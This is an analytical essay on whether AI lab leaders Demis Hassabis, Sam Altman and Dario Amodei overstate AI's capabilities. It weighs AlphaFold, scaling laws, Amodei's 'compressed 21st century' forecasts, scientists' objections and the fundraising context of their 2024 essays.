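# How AI lab leaders argue that AI's capabilities are real and underrated

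## The charge of hype and Demis Hassabis's answer, 2023 to 2024

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis are the best-known leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, later renamed Google DeepMind, in London in 2010. He led it until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). All three argue that the public underestimates what AI will be able to do. Critics call this hype, and often add that the three profit when people believe them.

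Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, and a lab has to pay for much of it before the model earns anything. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with money from outside investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) names Microsoft and SoftBank among OpenAI's investors. In an interview transcribed by the newsletter A Letter a Day, Amodei reasoned that more computing power gives a more capable model, which brings in more revenue. He put Anthropic's revenue at 100 million in 2023, 1 billion in 2024 and 10 billion in 2025, and said it would be crazy if the curve continued. Investors who accept this reasoning are in effect relying on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

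DeepMind doesn't need to raise such funding rounds. Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million, according to *Is AI the new crypto?* (Sloan, 2024), and Alphabet now funds it. That weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, because Alphabet has shareholders. Its shares fell about 5% on the news of Hassabis's change of role, which came alongside the departure of Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

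AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis gives a similar definition in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), using the human mind as the reference point because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which the AI evaluation group METR quotes, instead defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system that outperformed humans at most paid jobs but lacked some ability that ordinary adults have could meet OpenAI's definition but not Hassabis's. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power and more data. Hassabis calls it an "open empirical question" whether scaling alone will produce AGI.

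### Three charges in one word

Writers on hype disagree about whether motive belongs in the definition, so two people who call AI "hype" may be making different complaints. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks support from sound experiments or rigorous theory, whatever the speaker's motive. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) borrows a similar definition from Placani, who describes hype as the misrepresentation and overinflation of what AI can do. Belsunces Gonçalves includes motive in his definition, arguing that people use hype deliberately to secure economic, cultural and political ends.

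The charge of hype can mean at least three things: that today's AI systems do less than their sellers advertise, that predictions of AGI or superintelligence lack good grounds, or that AI leaders make their statements in order to raise money. Tests and ordinary use can settle the claim about products. The claim about predictions takes longer to settle, though anyone can examine the reasons for a prediction before its date arrives. Evidence about motives includes the timing of a statement, its audience, and whether the speaker ever says things that cost him money.

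A battery company's founder might advertise cells that store a fifth more energy than a rival's and predict that their successors will power airliners in fifteen years. If the cells store only a twentieth more, but the forecast rests on sound chemistry and the founder makes it mainly to attract engineers, only the product charge is true. If the cells perform as advertised, but the founder sincerely believes the forecast because of an arithmetic mistake, only the forecast charge is true. If the cells are good and the chemistry is sound, but the founder talks about airliners solely because a funding round is about to close, only the charge about motive is true. An investor who proved that motive would still not know whether the airliners will fly.

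A speaker's motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on, and it is reasonable to discount testimony from someone who gains by it. That discount does not apply to measured results, which need to be weighed separately.

### What Hassabis said

In interviews during 2023 and 2024, Hassabis accepted much of the charge that AI products were overhyped but rejected the charge that AI forecasts were. He gave his forecast first, at a Wall Street Journal conference in May 2023, about five months after the launch of ChatGPT. He said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", as Bove reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (2023). He extrapolated from the previous few years, when progress had been "pretty incredible", and saw no reason for it to slow down. Bove reported that expert estimates ran from a few years to a few decades,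 with some doubt about whether AGI can exist at all, which puts Hassabis toward the early end.

In the spring of 2024, Hassabis told the Financial Times that the scale of investment in AI brought hype and "maybe some grifting" of the sort people knew from crypto. Venture capital firms had put $42.5 billion into AI start-ups the year before. In the same interview, which Today in the Markets reposted as *Huge AI funding leads to hype and 'grifting', warns DeepMind's Hassabis*, he gave the first version of his two-sided answer, that AI was in a way "not hyped enough" and in some senses "too hyped". He said people were talking about things that were "just not real".

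He had evidence for the concession. Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, still produced made-up facts often enough that lawyers had filed submissions with fictitious citations, and many companies were holding back from using the models commercially. The chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had already warned companies against "AI washing", meaning false claims about their use of AI.

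In the same interview Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the next decade at about 50 per cent, and said this timeline had changed little since DeepMind began. He thought one or two critical breakthroughs were still missing. He also saw no limit to how far developers could push the large models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind chief doesn't see AI reaching its limits anytime soon*. These two views are compatible, because scaling can keep improving the models for years without providing everything that general intelligence requires.

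Hassabis conceded part of the charge on a podcast in August 2024. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* reports him saying that current AI was "hyped too much", that many people and start-ups claimed abilities the technology did not yet have, and that venture capitalists were chasing "crazy ideas". He also said that existing systems did not yet work as digital assistants. But he said people still underestimated AGI, and that he "wouldn't be surprised" if it came within a decade.

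By October 2024, Hassabis had shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and was making a stronger claim about AI's future. He said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* that AI might be "overhyped in the near term" but was "still massively underrated in the long term". Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" appeared the same autumn.

A critic may suspect that Hassabis found this concession easy to make, because it applied mostly to start-ups, their backers, and the investor frenzy that followed a rival's chatbot. The Decoder reported that he also expected many start-ups to fail because they could not meet the technology's demand for computing power, which would suit a lab with a rich parent. But Google was selling its own chatbot and assistant in 2024, and his remark about assistants covered those too. The concession was accurate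 either way, and it gives some reason to trust him, though less than an admission against his own interest would.

### AlphaFold as evidence

Hassabis's strongest evidence for the claim that people underrate AI was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He called it the best proof of concept for how AI could speed up science. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers had tried since the 1970s to predict that shape from the amino acid sequence alone. In 2020 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper presented AlphaFold2. It has since predicted the structures of virtually all the 200 million known proteins, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Hassabis and Jumper the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

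Predicting a protein's shape is hard because an average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, by Hassabis's estimate, far too many for any computer to try one by one. AlphaFold instead learned patterns in how sequences fold from about 150,000 structures, which structural biologists had worked out over several decades with expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. It can then propose a plausible shape for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. DeepMind put the predictions in a free database, and by the spring of 2024 more than a million biologists were using AlphaFold.

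AlphaFold was strong evidence in 2024 that AI amounted to more than fluent chatbots and investor excitement. Working scientists relied on its predictions, which addressed a problem they had been unable to solve for half a century. This also shows why Hassabis could say that medicine need not wait for AGI. His further claim, that AI could already "revolutionize drug discovery", goes beyond what AlphaFold had done. AlphaFold2 predicts something like a still photograph of a protein, but a drug has to work in the body, where proteins move and interact.

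AlphaFold is much weaker as evidence about AGI, and Hassabis's own account of it shows why. He looks for three features in a problem before applying this kind of AI: a vast space of possible answers, enough data (or a simulator) to learn the layout of that space, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding has all three, though Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that the achievement rested on decades of experimental work on protein structures. Much of what people do all day, such as deciding which question is worth asking or calming an angry customer, has no agreed score and no archive comparable to the 150,000 solved protein structures.

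DeepMind's researchers make the same distinction. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rate systems separately on performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). In their table, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), AlphaFold has the top performance rating, "Superhuman", but is classed as narrow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, likewise counts it as superhuman at one task. AlphaFold is not a small version of the language models that people usually have in mind when they discuss AGI, so its success is little evidence that scaling those models will work.

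AlphaFold supports a more modest long-term claim. Hassabis conjectures that most natural systems have a structure that a neural network can learn, because whatever survives in nature tends to be stable and patterned. If he is right, proteins are the first of many such problems. He names fusion energy, weather and materials design among the others. A series of narrow successes as large as AlphaFold would show that the public had underrated AI, even if nobody ever built AGI.

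### Whether the answer can fail

The two halves of Hassabis's answer do not contradict each other, because one is about what products could do in 2024 and the other is about what AI will eventually do. Investors can pay too much for AI companies today even if the public expects too little of AI over the next twenty years. Albert Edwards, a strategist at Société Générale whom Sloan quotes, compared the AI boom with the technology bubble of the late 1990s. His comparison is a reasonable warning about share prices, but it is not evidence of how capable AI will become.

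Only the short-term half of Hassabis's claim could be tested in 2024. A tester could ask a model to write a legal brief and count the false citations. No observation that year, or in any particular later year, could refute the claim that AI is underrated "in the long term", because if nothing remarkable has happened by 2035, the long term may not have arrived yet. "Underrated" also compares what AI will do with what people expect of it, and in the Axios interview Hassabis measured neither, appealing instead to having thought about the subject for 30 years.

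Belsunces Gonçalves calls this pattern "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation at some undefined future time, which almost nobody can verify now. That is a fair description of "massively underrated in the long term", though a claim that nobody can check yet may still be true. He also says that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles, but his evidence for this motive is thin, because he lists forecasts by several leaders without matching their dates to any financing. This explanation fits Hassabis poorly, since he had no funding rounds to close and said his timeline had barely changed since 2010.

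Hassabis did come closer to a testable claim when he gave even odds on AGI within ten years, but even that forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 10 per cent. If AGI arrives by the spring of 2034, Hassabis will have given that outcome five times the probability the sceptic did, and he will deserve a good deal of credit. If it does not arrive, the sceptic will have given the actual outcome only 1.8 times the probability Hassabis did (0.9 divided by 0.5), so a single miss would count only weakly against him. The looser phrase "within a decade" is harder still to test because its deadline moves whenever he repeats it, from 2033 when he spoke in 2023 to 2034 a year later.

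A forecast date for AGI is of little use without an agreed standard for when AGI has been reached, and in 2024 there was none. Altman said that year that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year in which AGI arrived (Scientific American, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). In March 2026, researchers at Hassabis's own lab wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress toward it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The framework would test systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, using tasks the systems have not seen before, and compare their scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The paper describes one possible system that beats the median person on all ten faculties and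 another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Years could separate the two, so a forecast of "AGI within a decade" might come true only by the lower standard.

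## The arguments of "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace", autumn 2024

Altman and Amodei each published a long-range case for AI in the autumn of 2024. Altman argues in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence is coming and may come soon. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), assumes that very capable AI will arrive and asks how fast it could then improve medicine and other fields. Altman's forecast could therefore be correct even if Amodei is wrong about medicine.

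### Altman's route to superintelligence

Altman posted his essay on 23 September 2024. It is short, and most of it describes the prosperity he expects. The argument itself concerns deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Deep learning worked. It can learn any distribution of data, or the rules that produce the data.
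2. It gets predictably better with scale.
3. People keep putting more resources into it.
4. Researchers will solve the problems that remain.
5. So superintelligence will come, possibly in "a few thousand days".

Counting from the day Altman posted "The Intelligence Age", 2,000 days ends in March 2030 and 5,000 days ends in June 2038. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, also converted the days to years and pointed out that Altman was not predicting overnight change. Altman wrote that superintelligence "may take longer", so its arrival in 2045 would be consistent with the essay.

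Altman's claim of predictable improvement has good support, but only for a narrower measure than his argument needs. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error (how badly it guesses the next word of unfamiliar text) falls along a smooth curve as computing power and data grow. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes roughly the same percentage of the error that can still be removed. Developers can use these curves, known as scaling laws, to estimate a model's error before they train it, but not to predict whether it will be able to design an experiment or find the flaw in a contract. Altman writes that, "to a shocking degree of precision", more computing power and data make deep learning better at helping people solve hard problems, but that precision applies to prediction error, not to this broader ability.

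Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore leave a model failing at a long task for years before it quickly starts to succeed. This means a sceptic cannot infer from today's failures that an ability is far off, but Altman cannot use the trend to predict when it will arrive either.

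He also does not explain what a system would have to do to count as superintelligent. He mentions that progress might speed up if AI systems become good enough to help build their successors, but he puts this "further down the road" and does not estimate how large the effect would be.

If AI progress comes from scale, someone has to pay for that scale, and Altman uses "The Intelligence Age" to urge people to do so. He writes that computing power has to become cheap and abundant, "which requires lots of energy and chips". Otherwise, he warns, AI will be a scarce resource that wars get fought over and that mostly serves the rich. His forecast is therefore conditional, and if the data centres are not built, he can blame a missed prediction on the shortage. A year later he connected computing power to medicine, writing "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", which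 the AI publication Transformer quoted in August 2026. Much of Amodei's essay explains why computing power would not be enough.

### Powerful AI and its limits

Amodei thought the AI he had in mind could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He then put timing aside and asked what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived. He called it "powerful AI" because he found the term AGI imprecise and loaded with hype. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch. It could use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It could carry out tasks that take days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where necessary. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained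 it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. He summarized all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Someone could check a system against these criteria one at a time, but not against Altman's "superintelligence", which he doesn't define. People would still argue over the comparison with Nobel Prize winners, because there is no agreed test for it.

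Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such AI would do. One is that it would transform the world within seconds or days, as superior intelligence builds on itself and solves everything. He thinks this ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The other is that extra intelligence would add very little, because real-world data or social factors already limit progress. He notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised this view, but says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

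To find a position between them he borrows from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes asking the same thing about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful? He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, and he lists five factors that can hold them down:

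- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machines run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
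- Constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws, including the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation needs.

Amodei argues that most of these limits loosen with time. An AI might, for example, invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He also expects AI to improve AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the other limits will remain. His position is much more cautious than Altman's.

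### The compressed 21st century

The essay's best-known claim is that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He estimates that a few discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. If AI raised the rate tenfold, to ten a year, biologists would have 50 such discoveries after five years and 100 after ten.

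The argument then depends on whether intelligence limits the rate of discovery. Amodei thinks it does, first because a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. That is reasonable, though the same pattern would appear if early success brought a scientist more money and better students. He adds that successful projects are often scrappy ones that nobody thought promising, so ingenuity seems to matter more than massive funding.

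He also argues that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing. For most of that time, however, nobody had established what CRISPR did. Researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987 but did not demonstrate that they belonged to a bacterial immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. A cleverer scientist might have worked out what CRISPR did sooner, but would still have needed experiments to confirm it.

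Amodei's remaining reason is that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because that would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes. Some number of trials is unavoidable, and each takes time.

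A simple calculation, which Amodei does not make, shows how much this matters. Suppose a research project takes ten years, and two of those years go on things nobody can hurry, such as waiting for mice to age. If AI does the other eight years' work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 years. It runs only 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than five times faster. At 3.6 times the speed, 50 to 100 years of work would take 14 to 28 years. (The one-fifth is an illustration; nobody has measured the true share.)

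Amodei answers that projects can run in parallel. If 2.8 times as many projects ran at once, each 3.6 times faster, the number of discoveries per year would still rise tenfold. This is a fair answer for discoveries in general, but the extra projects would need extra laboratories, animals and eventually patients, and they would not speed up a discovery that has to wait for another. A cure that needed four of these faster projects in sequence would still take more than 11 years.

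Protein design is a real example. Scientists often want a binder, a small protein that binds tightly to a chosen target, because many modern drugs work that way. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that designing a new one used to take months per target. In August 2026 the company reported that Claude had designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and that 22 to 35 per cent of its designs bound, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that such testing still takes weeks, regardless of the software used.

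### What Amodei expects medicine to achieve

Amodei derives a list of predicted results from the compressed century. He says the list rests on no rigorous methodology and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. It includes reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He supports the lifespan figure by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. He concedes that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly in childhood, and that slowing ageing would take quite different methods. The historical trend therefore only weakly supports the forecast.

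Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, so he thinks human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. With AI, he says, reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible". The essay doesn't calculate how far the existing trend would go, but a 2% annual decline would cut the death rate by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take about 148 years. The trend therefore fits "most cancer", but a 95% reduction this century would require AI to achieve more than ordinary progress would. A trend in deaths is also poor evidence about new cases, since better treatment can save patients without preventing tumours.

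Amodei expected some readers to take all this for advertising. Near the start, he says that he and Anthropic had mostly avoided talking about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". He adds that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns. He also dislikes AI leaders who talk like a prophet leading people to salvation. These remarks don't rebut the charge, because a shrewd salesman could have written them too. His hedges are more useful because they identify factors that could slow AI down, which critics can examine.

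### The scientists' objections

In August 2026 the business news site The Information used Amodei's image of the prophet to criticize the industry in an article headlined *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. The article opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies the use of AI in healthcare and considers himself a Hassabis superfan. The same month, Transformer set out the scientific case against expecting a quick cure for cancer.

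Much of that case concerns missing data. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and researchers have no dataset on it comparable to the archive of solved protein structures that AlphaFold was trained on. A biopsy captures some of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring a cell's contents kills it, so researchers cannot watch those cells evolve. Plenty of old laboratory data survives, but the chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can clean it up. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist, argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

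Amodei had answered part of this in 2024. He thinks AI should be seen as a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, invents better ways to measure, and directs robots or human technicians to do the work, not as a tool for analysing existing data. Such a system could collect the missing data, which is a good reply to anyone who says that AI cannot learn what nobody has measured. The reply is weaker against the point that somebody must still do the measuring. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with laboratory biology and that no one can yet reproduce the human hand. If he is right, millions of AI biologists would compete for a limited supply of technicians and mice, which would undercut the plan to run many projects in parallel.

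Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Halving a drug's effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. A drug that works very well needs fewer patients and is easier to get approved, and he cites the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. In a later essay he asked regulators to prepare for many such drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replies that a better drug does not shorten the wait for the outcome, because a trial has to run for five years to show whether patients stay in remission that long.

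Each argument is right about some diseases. If most untreated patients die within a year, a trial will show within about a year that a drug keeps nearly all of them alive. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's would take much longer, because healthy people take many years to develop the disease. Amodei and Teslo both want trials to use earlier signs, such as a substance in the blood that predicts the outcome. AI might help find those signs, but researchers would need data from human trials to confirm them, and for now those trials run at the usual speed.

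In November 2026 Amodei repeated the claim more starkly, saying in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). The timeline was close to that of his essay, which had imagined its results arriving seven to 12 years after 2024, but he left out the essay's qualifications. In the essay he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. Three months before the video, in August, he had written that talk of AI curing cancer was by then "more a cliche than it is inspiring".

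Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the new timeline impossible. So did Topol, who said he remained very optimistic about AI's effect on health. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely", because most of biology was still unmapped and proof from randomised human trials would take the longest. Marcus (2026) collected Topol's and Ricks's replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI companies, but Topol and Ricks are not hostile to the technology. Ricks had argued in March for more specialised models like AlphaFold, while describing humanity as "a toddler in the language of biology", according to Angelo (2026). They object mainly to the date. This objection counts heavily against the November statement but less against the essay, whose timeline starts only once powerful AI exists.

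### Wolf's objection about questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that more of the same AI would produce great discoveries. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he recalls that he was a straight-A student who turned out to be a mediocre researcher, because he could answer questions but found it hard to challenge what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building the same sort of student, and on current trends he expects "a country of yes-men on servers". The hardest tests for AI models consist of difficult questions with known answers, whereas a breakthrough usually starts with a question that nobody has thought to ask.

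Wolf agrees with Amodei that one or two big discoveries a year account for most scientific progress, and both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei takes the long delay before anyone used CRISPR for gene editing as evidence that smarter scientists could have achieved much more, while Wolf thinks it shows that progress depends on someone asking whether a familiar thing might have an entirely different use. Wolf also says he is fairly sure AI will soon produce a mathematical proof more elegant than the best human ones, but that this would not count against his view because someone else would have posed the problem.

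The best reply to Wolf is that biology may not need many Einsteins. His examples of discovery are Copernicus and special relativity, but most of the discoveries on Amodei's list are tools. Biologists did not have to overturn common sense to know they wanted cheaper genome sequencing or a sharper microscope. They had to work out how to get them, which is closer to the sort of problem Wolf thinks AI can solve. Wolf's objection also concerns how companies train and test their models now, so it would be weaker if they found a way to reward models for asking good questions.

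In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Its researchers had set about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database, and the agents found the system mostly on their own, according to Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*. Other coverage, including Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, soon described the finding as controversial. If the finding holds up, it counts against Wolf's picture of models that only fill gaps between things people already know. But people chose to start the search, and Anthropic's experts do not know what the system does. The finding is closer to biologists' 1987 observation of strange repeated DNA than to the later idea of using CRISPR to edit genes.

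## The essays read as fundraising, from the 2024 rounds to the 2026 warnings

Altman and Amodei both published their essays while their companies were seeking money, and some readers took the essays for appeals to investors.

### The rounds of autumn 2024

When Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024, OpenAI was close to finishing a funding round. The Information had reported that the company wanted $5 billion to $7 billion and was asking each investor for at least $250 million, as Alberto Romero noted in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Nine days after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

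Anthropic was looking for money too. Romero relayed another report from The Information that Anthropic was trying to benefit from investors' interest in OpenAI's round. That September, the press reported that Anthropic was discussing a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace" on 11 October, and six weeks later Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion.

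Altman gave no reason for publishing when he did, as heise online pointed out in *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler found the timing the most interesting thing about the essay. In *An AI Call to Arms*, he read it as a plea to governments, whose annual debate at the United Nations General Assembly was about to open, for the electricity and other resources that investors could not supply alone. The passage about energy and chips supports this reading. Siegler had also considered whether Altman wanted to help close the round, prepare the public for its announcement, or head off a backlash against a start-up raising more than $6 billion. A plea to governments would still be self-interested, but it would not be a pitch to investors.

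Romero wrote that sceptics would see the essay as "an investor pitch in the shape of a philosophical essay". He doubted this himself, because OpenAI already had more interested investors than it needed, reportedly including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. That is a good reason to think Altman didn't need the essay to fill this round. It is weaker evidence about later rounds, because an essay can interest investors before a round is announced. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, at a valuation of $300 billion.

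The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI raises money so often. Suppose a company spends half its time in or near a funding round. An essay unrelated to fundraising would coincide with a round half the time, and one written for investors would do so every time. The coincidence should then only double the odds that the essay was a pitch. Altman had also written this sort of essay before. Romero mentions his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", which described a coming era of abundance.

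### What the academic studies found

Some academics have looked for salesmanship in the essays' wording. Pérez-Urbina made the most systematic attempt in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), where he looked for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He listed 19 AI executives and investors, picked the seven who had written most on the subject, and took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. Hassabis was on the list but had published nothing that met the study's criteria, which excluded interviews.

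Pérez-Urbina then labelled the texts sentence by sentence. A vision of utopia counted as pro-technology, for example, while a proposal to manage a risk through laws or institutions counted against. He gave some labels double weight, adjusted the totals for length, and subtracted the points against technology from the points for it. A text with 10 points for and 5 against would score 5. He also measured how balanced each text was by dividing the smaller total by the sum of the two. The same text would get a third, on a scale from zero (only one side appears) to a half (both sides are equal).

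Pérez-Urbina classified Altman's essay as strongly pro-technology. He put Amodei's in a milder category he calls "Benign Techno-Optimism", which combines utopian hopes with remedies that aren't mainly technical and with doubts that technology brings progress by itself. This fits the difference between their arguments, since Amodei spent much of his essay on what could hold AI back.

Altman's July 2024 op-ed in The Washington Post scored as only moderately pro-technology. His writing therefore became much more one-sided within two months, as the funding round took shape. This fits the fundraising reading, but a change of subject could also explain it, because the op-ed was about who would control AI. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that an author's texts may differ because of their purpose and audience, even if the author's beliefs have not changed.

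His score is also a poor measure of overstatement, because a writer who answers an objection gains a pro-technology point even if the answer is correct. Pérez-Urbina suggests that milder optimism might be a more sophisticated way of protecting the industry from criticism. He may be right, but if both plain and cautious optimism count as pitches, nothing a lab leader writes could be evidence against the charge.

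Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared "The Intelligence Age" and "Machines of Loving Grace" in detail and found four rhetorical moves in both:

- The writer distances himself from prophets and then prophesies.
- He presents AGI as the next stage of history, when in fact particular companies chose to build it.
- He admits there are risks, but the admission doesn't change his conclusion.
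- He describes a future that nobody can reach without companies like his, while saying almost nothing about his own.

Altman and Amodei are competitors with different attitudes to risk, so Barkett thinks they had reason to write different essays. Because their essays are similar, he concludes that running a leading AI company pushes a person toward this kind of writing. He calls the explanation that the essays are aimed at investors "not wrong" but incomplete, because they also help establish who gets to speak for the future. He doesn't accuse Amodei of bad faith.

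The four moves fit Amodei's essay better than Altman's. Barkett writes that both men open by distancing themselves from prophecy, but only Amodei does, in his remarks about propagandists and prophets. Barkett's only evidence for Altman is a sentence conceding that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story". That sentence is about risk and comes late, after the forecast of superintelligence and the request for chips. Barkett also calls it Altman's "single concession to risk", but Altman goes on to say that AI could change labour markets for the worse as well as for the better.

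Two companies seeking investors in the same autumn would have reason to write alike, and Barkett grants that shared market pressures may account for part of the similarity. A comparison with Hassabis, or with someone who had no company to fund, would help to separate this explanation from Barkett's own. Barkett also acknowledges that he has no evidence about how readers responded, so he cannot say whether the essays persuaded any investors.

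Belsunces Gonçalves, who coined the term "deep hype", gives finance a larger role. In a theoretical paper, he drew on statements by AGI's promoters to sort the uncertainty around AGI into nine kinds, including uncertainty about what the term means, when AGI will arrive and how it will make money. Venture capitalists back companies long before those companies make a profit, hoping for enormous returns. He argues that a vague, distant goal suits these investors because it can keep attracting money and has no deadline to miss. He cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI by a financial benchmark of at least $100 billion in profits.

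That agreement shows that AGI had become a term in a business deal as well as a scientific goal. But although the argument explains why vague promises attract capital, it doesn't show why a particular person made one. It also fits Amodei's essay poorly, because he described the AI he had in mind fairly specifically. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that frightening predictions sustain deep hype just as hopeful ones do, because both keep money and attention on AGI. Several critics made that argument about Anthropic in 2026.

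### Warnings as a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that an app can control people's minds has accepted the most flattering account of its abilities. In 2026, critics applied the idea to companies that issue such warnings about their own products.

In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 38-page essay about AI's dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" without knowing whether its institutions could handle it. Quartz counted the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times and thought the essay also read as a positioning statement. In May, The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discussed such warnings alongside the tens of billions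 of dollars that companies like Anthropic were raising.

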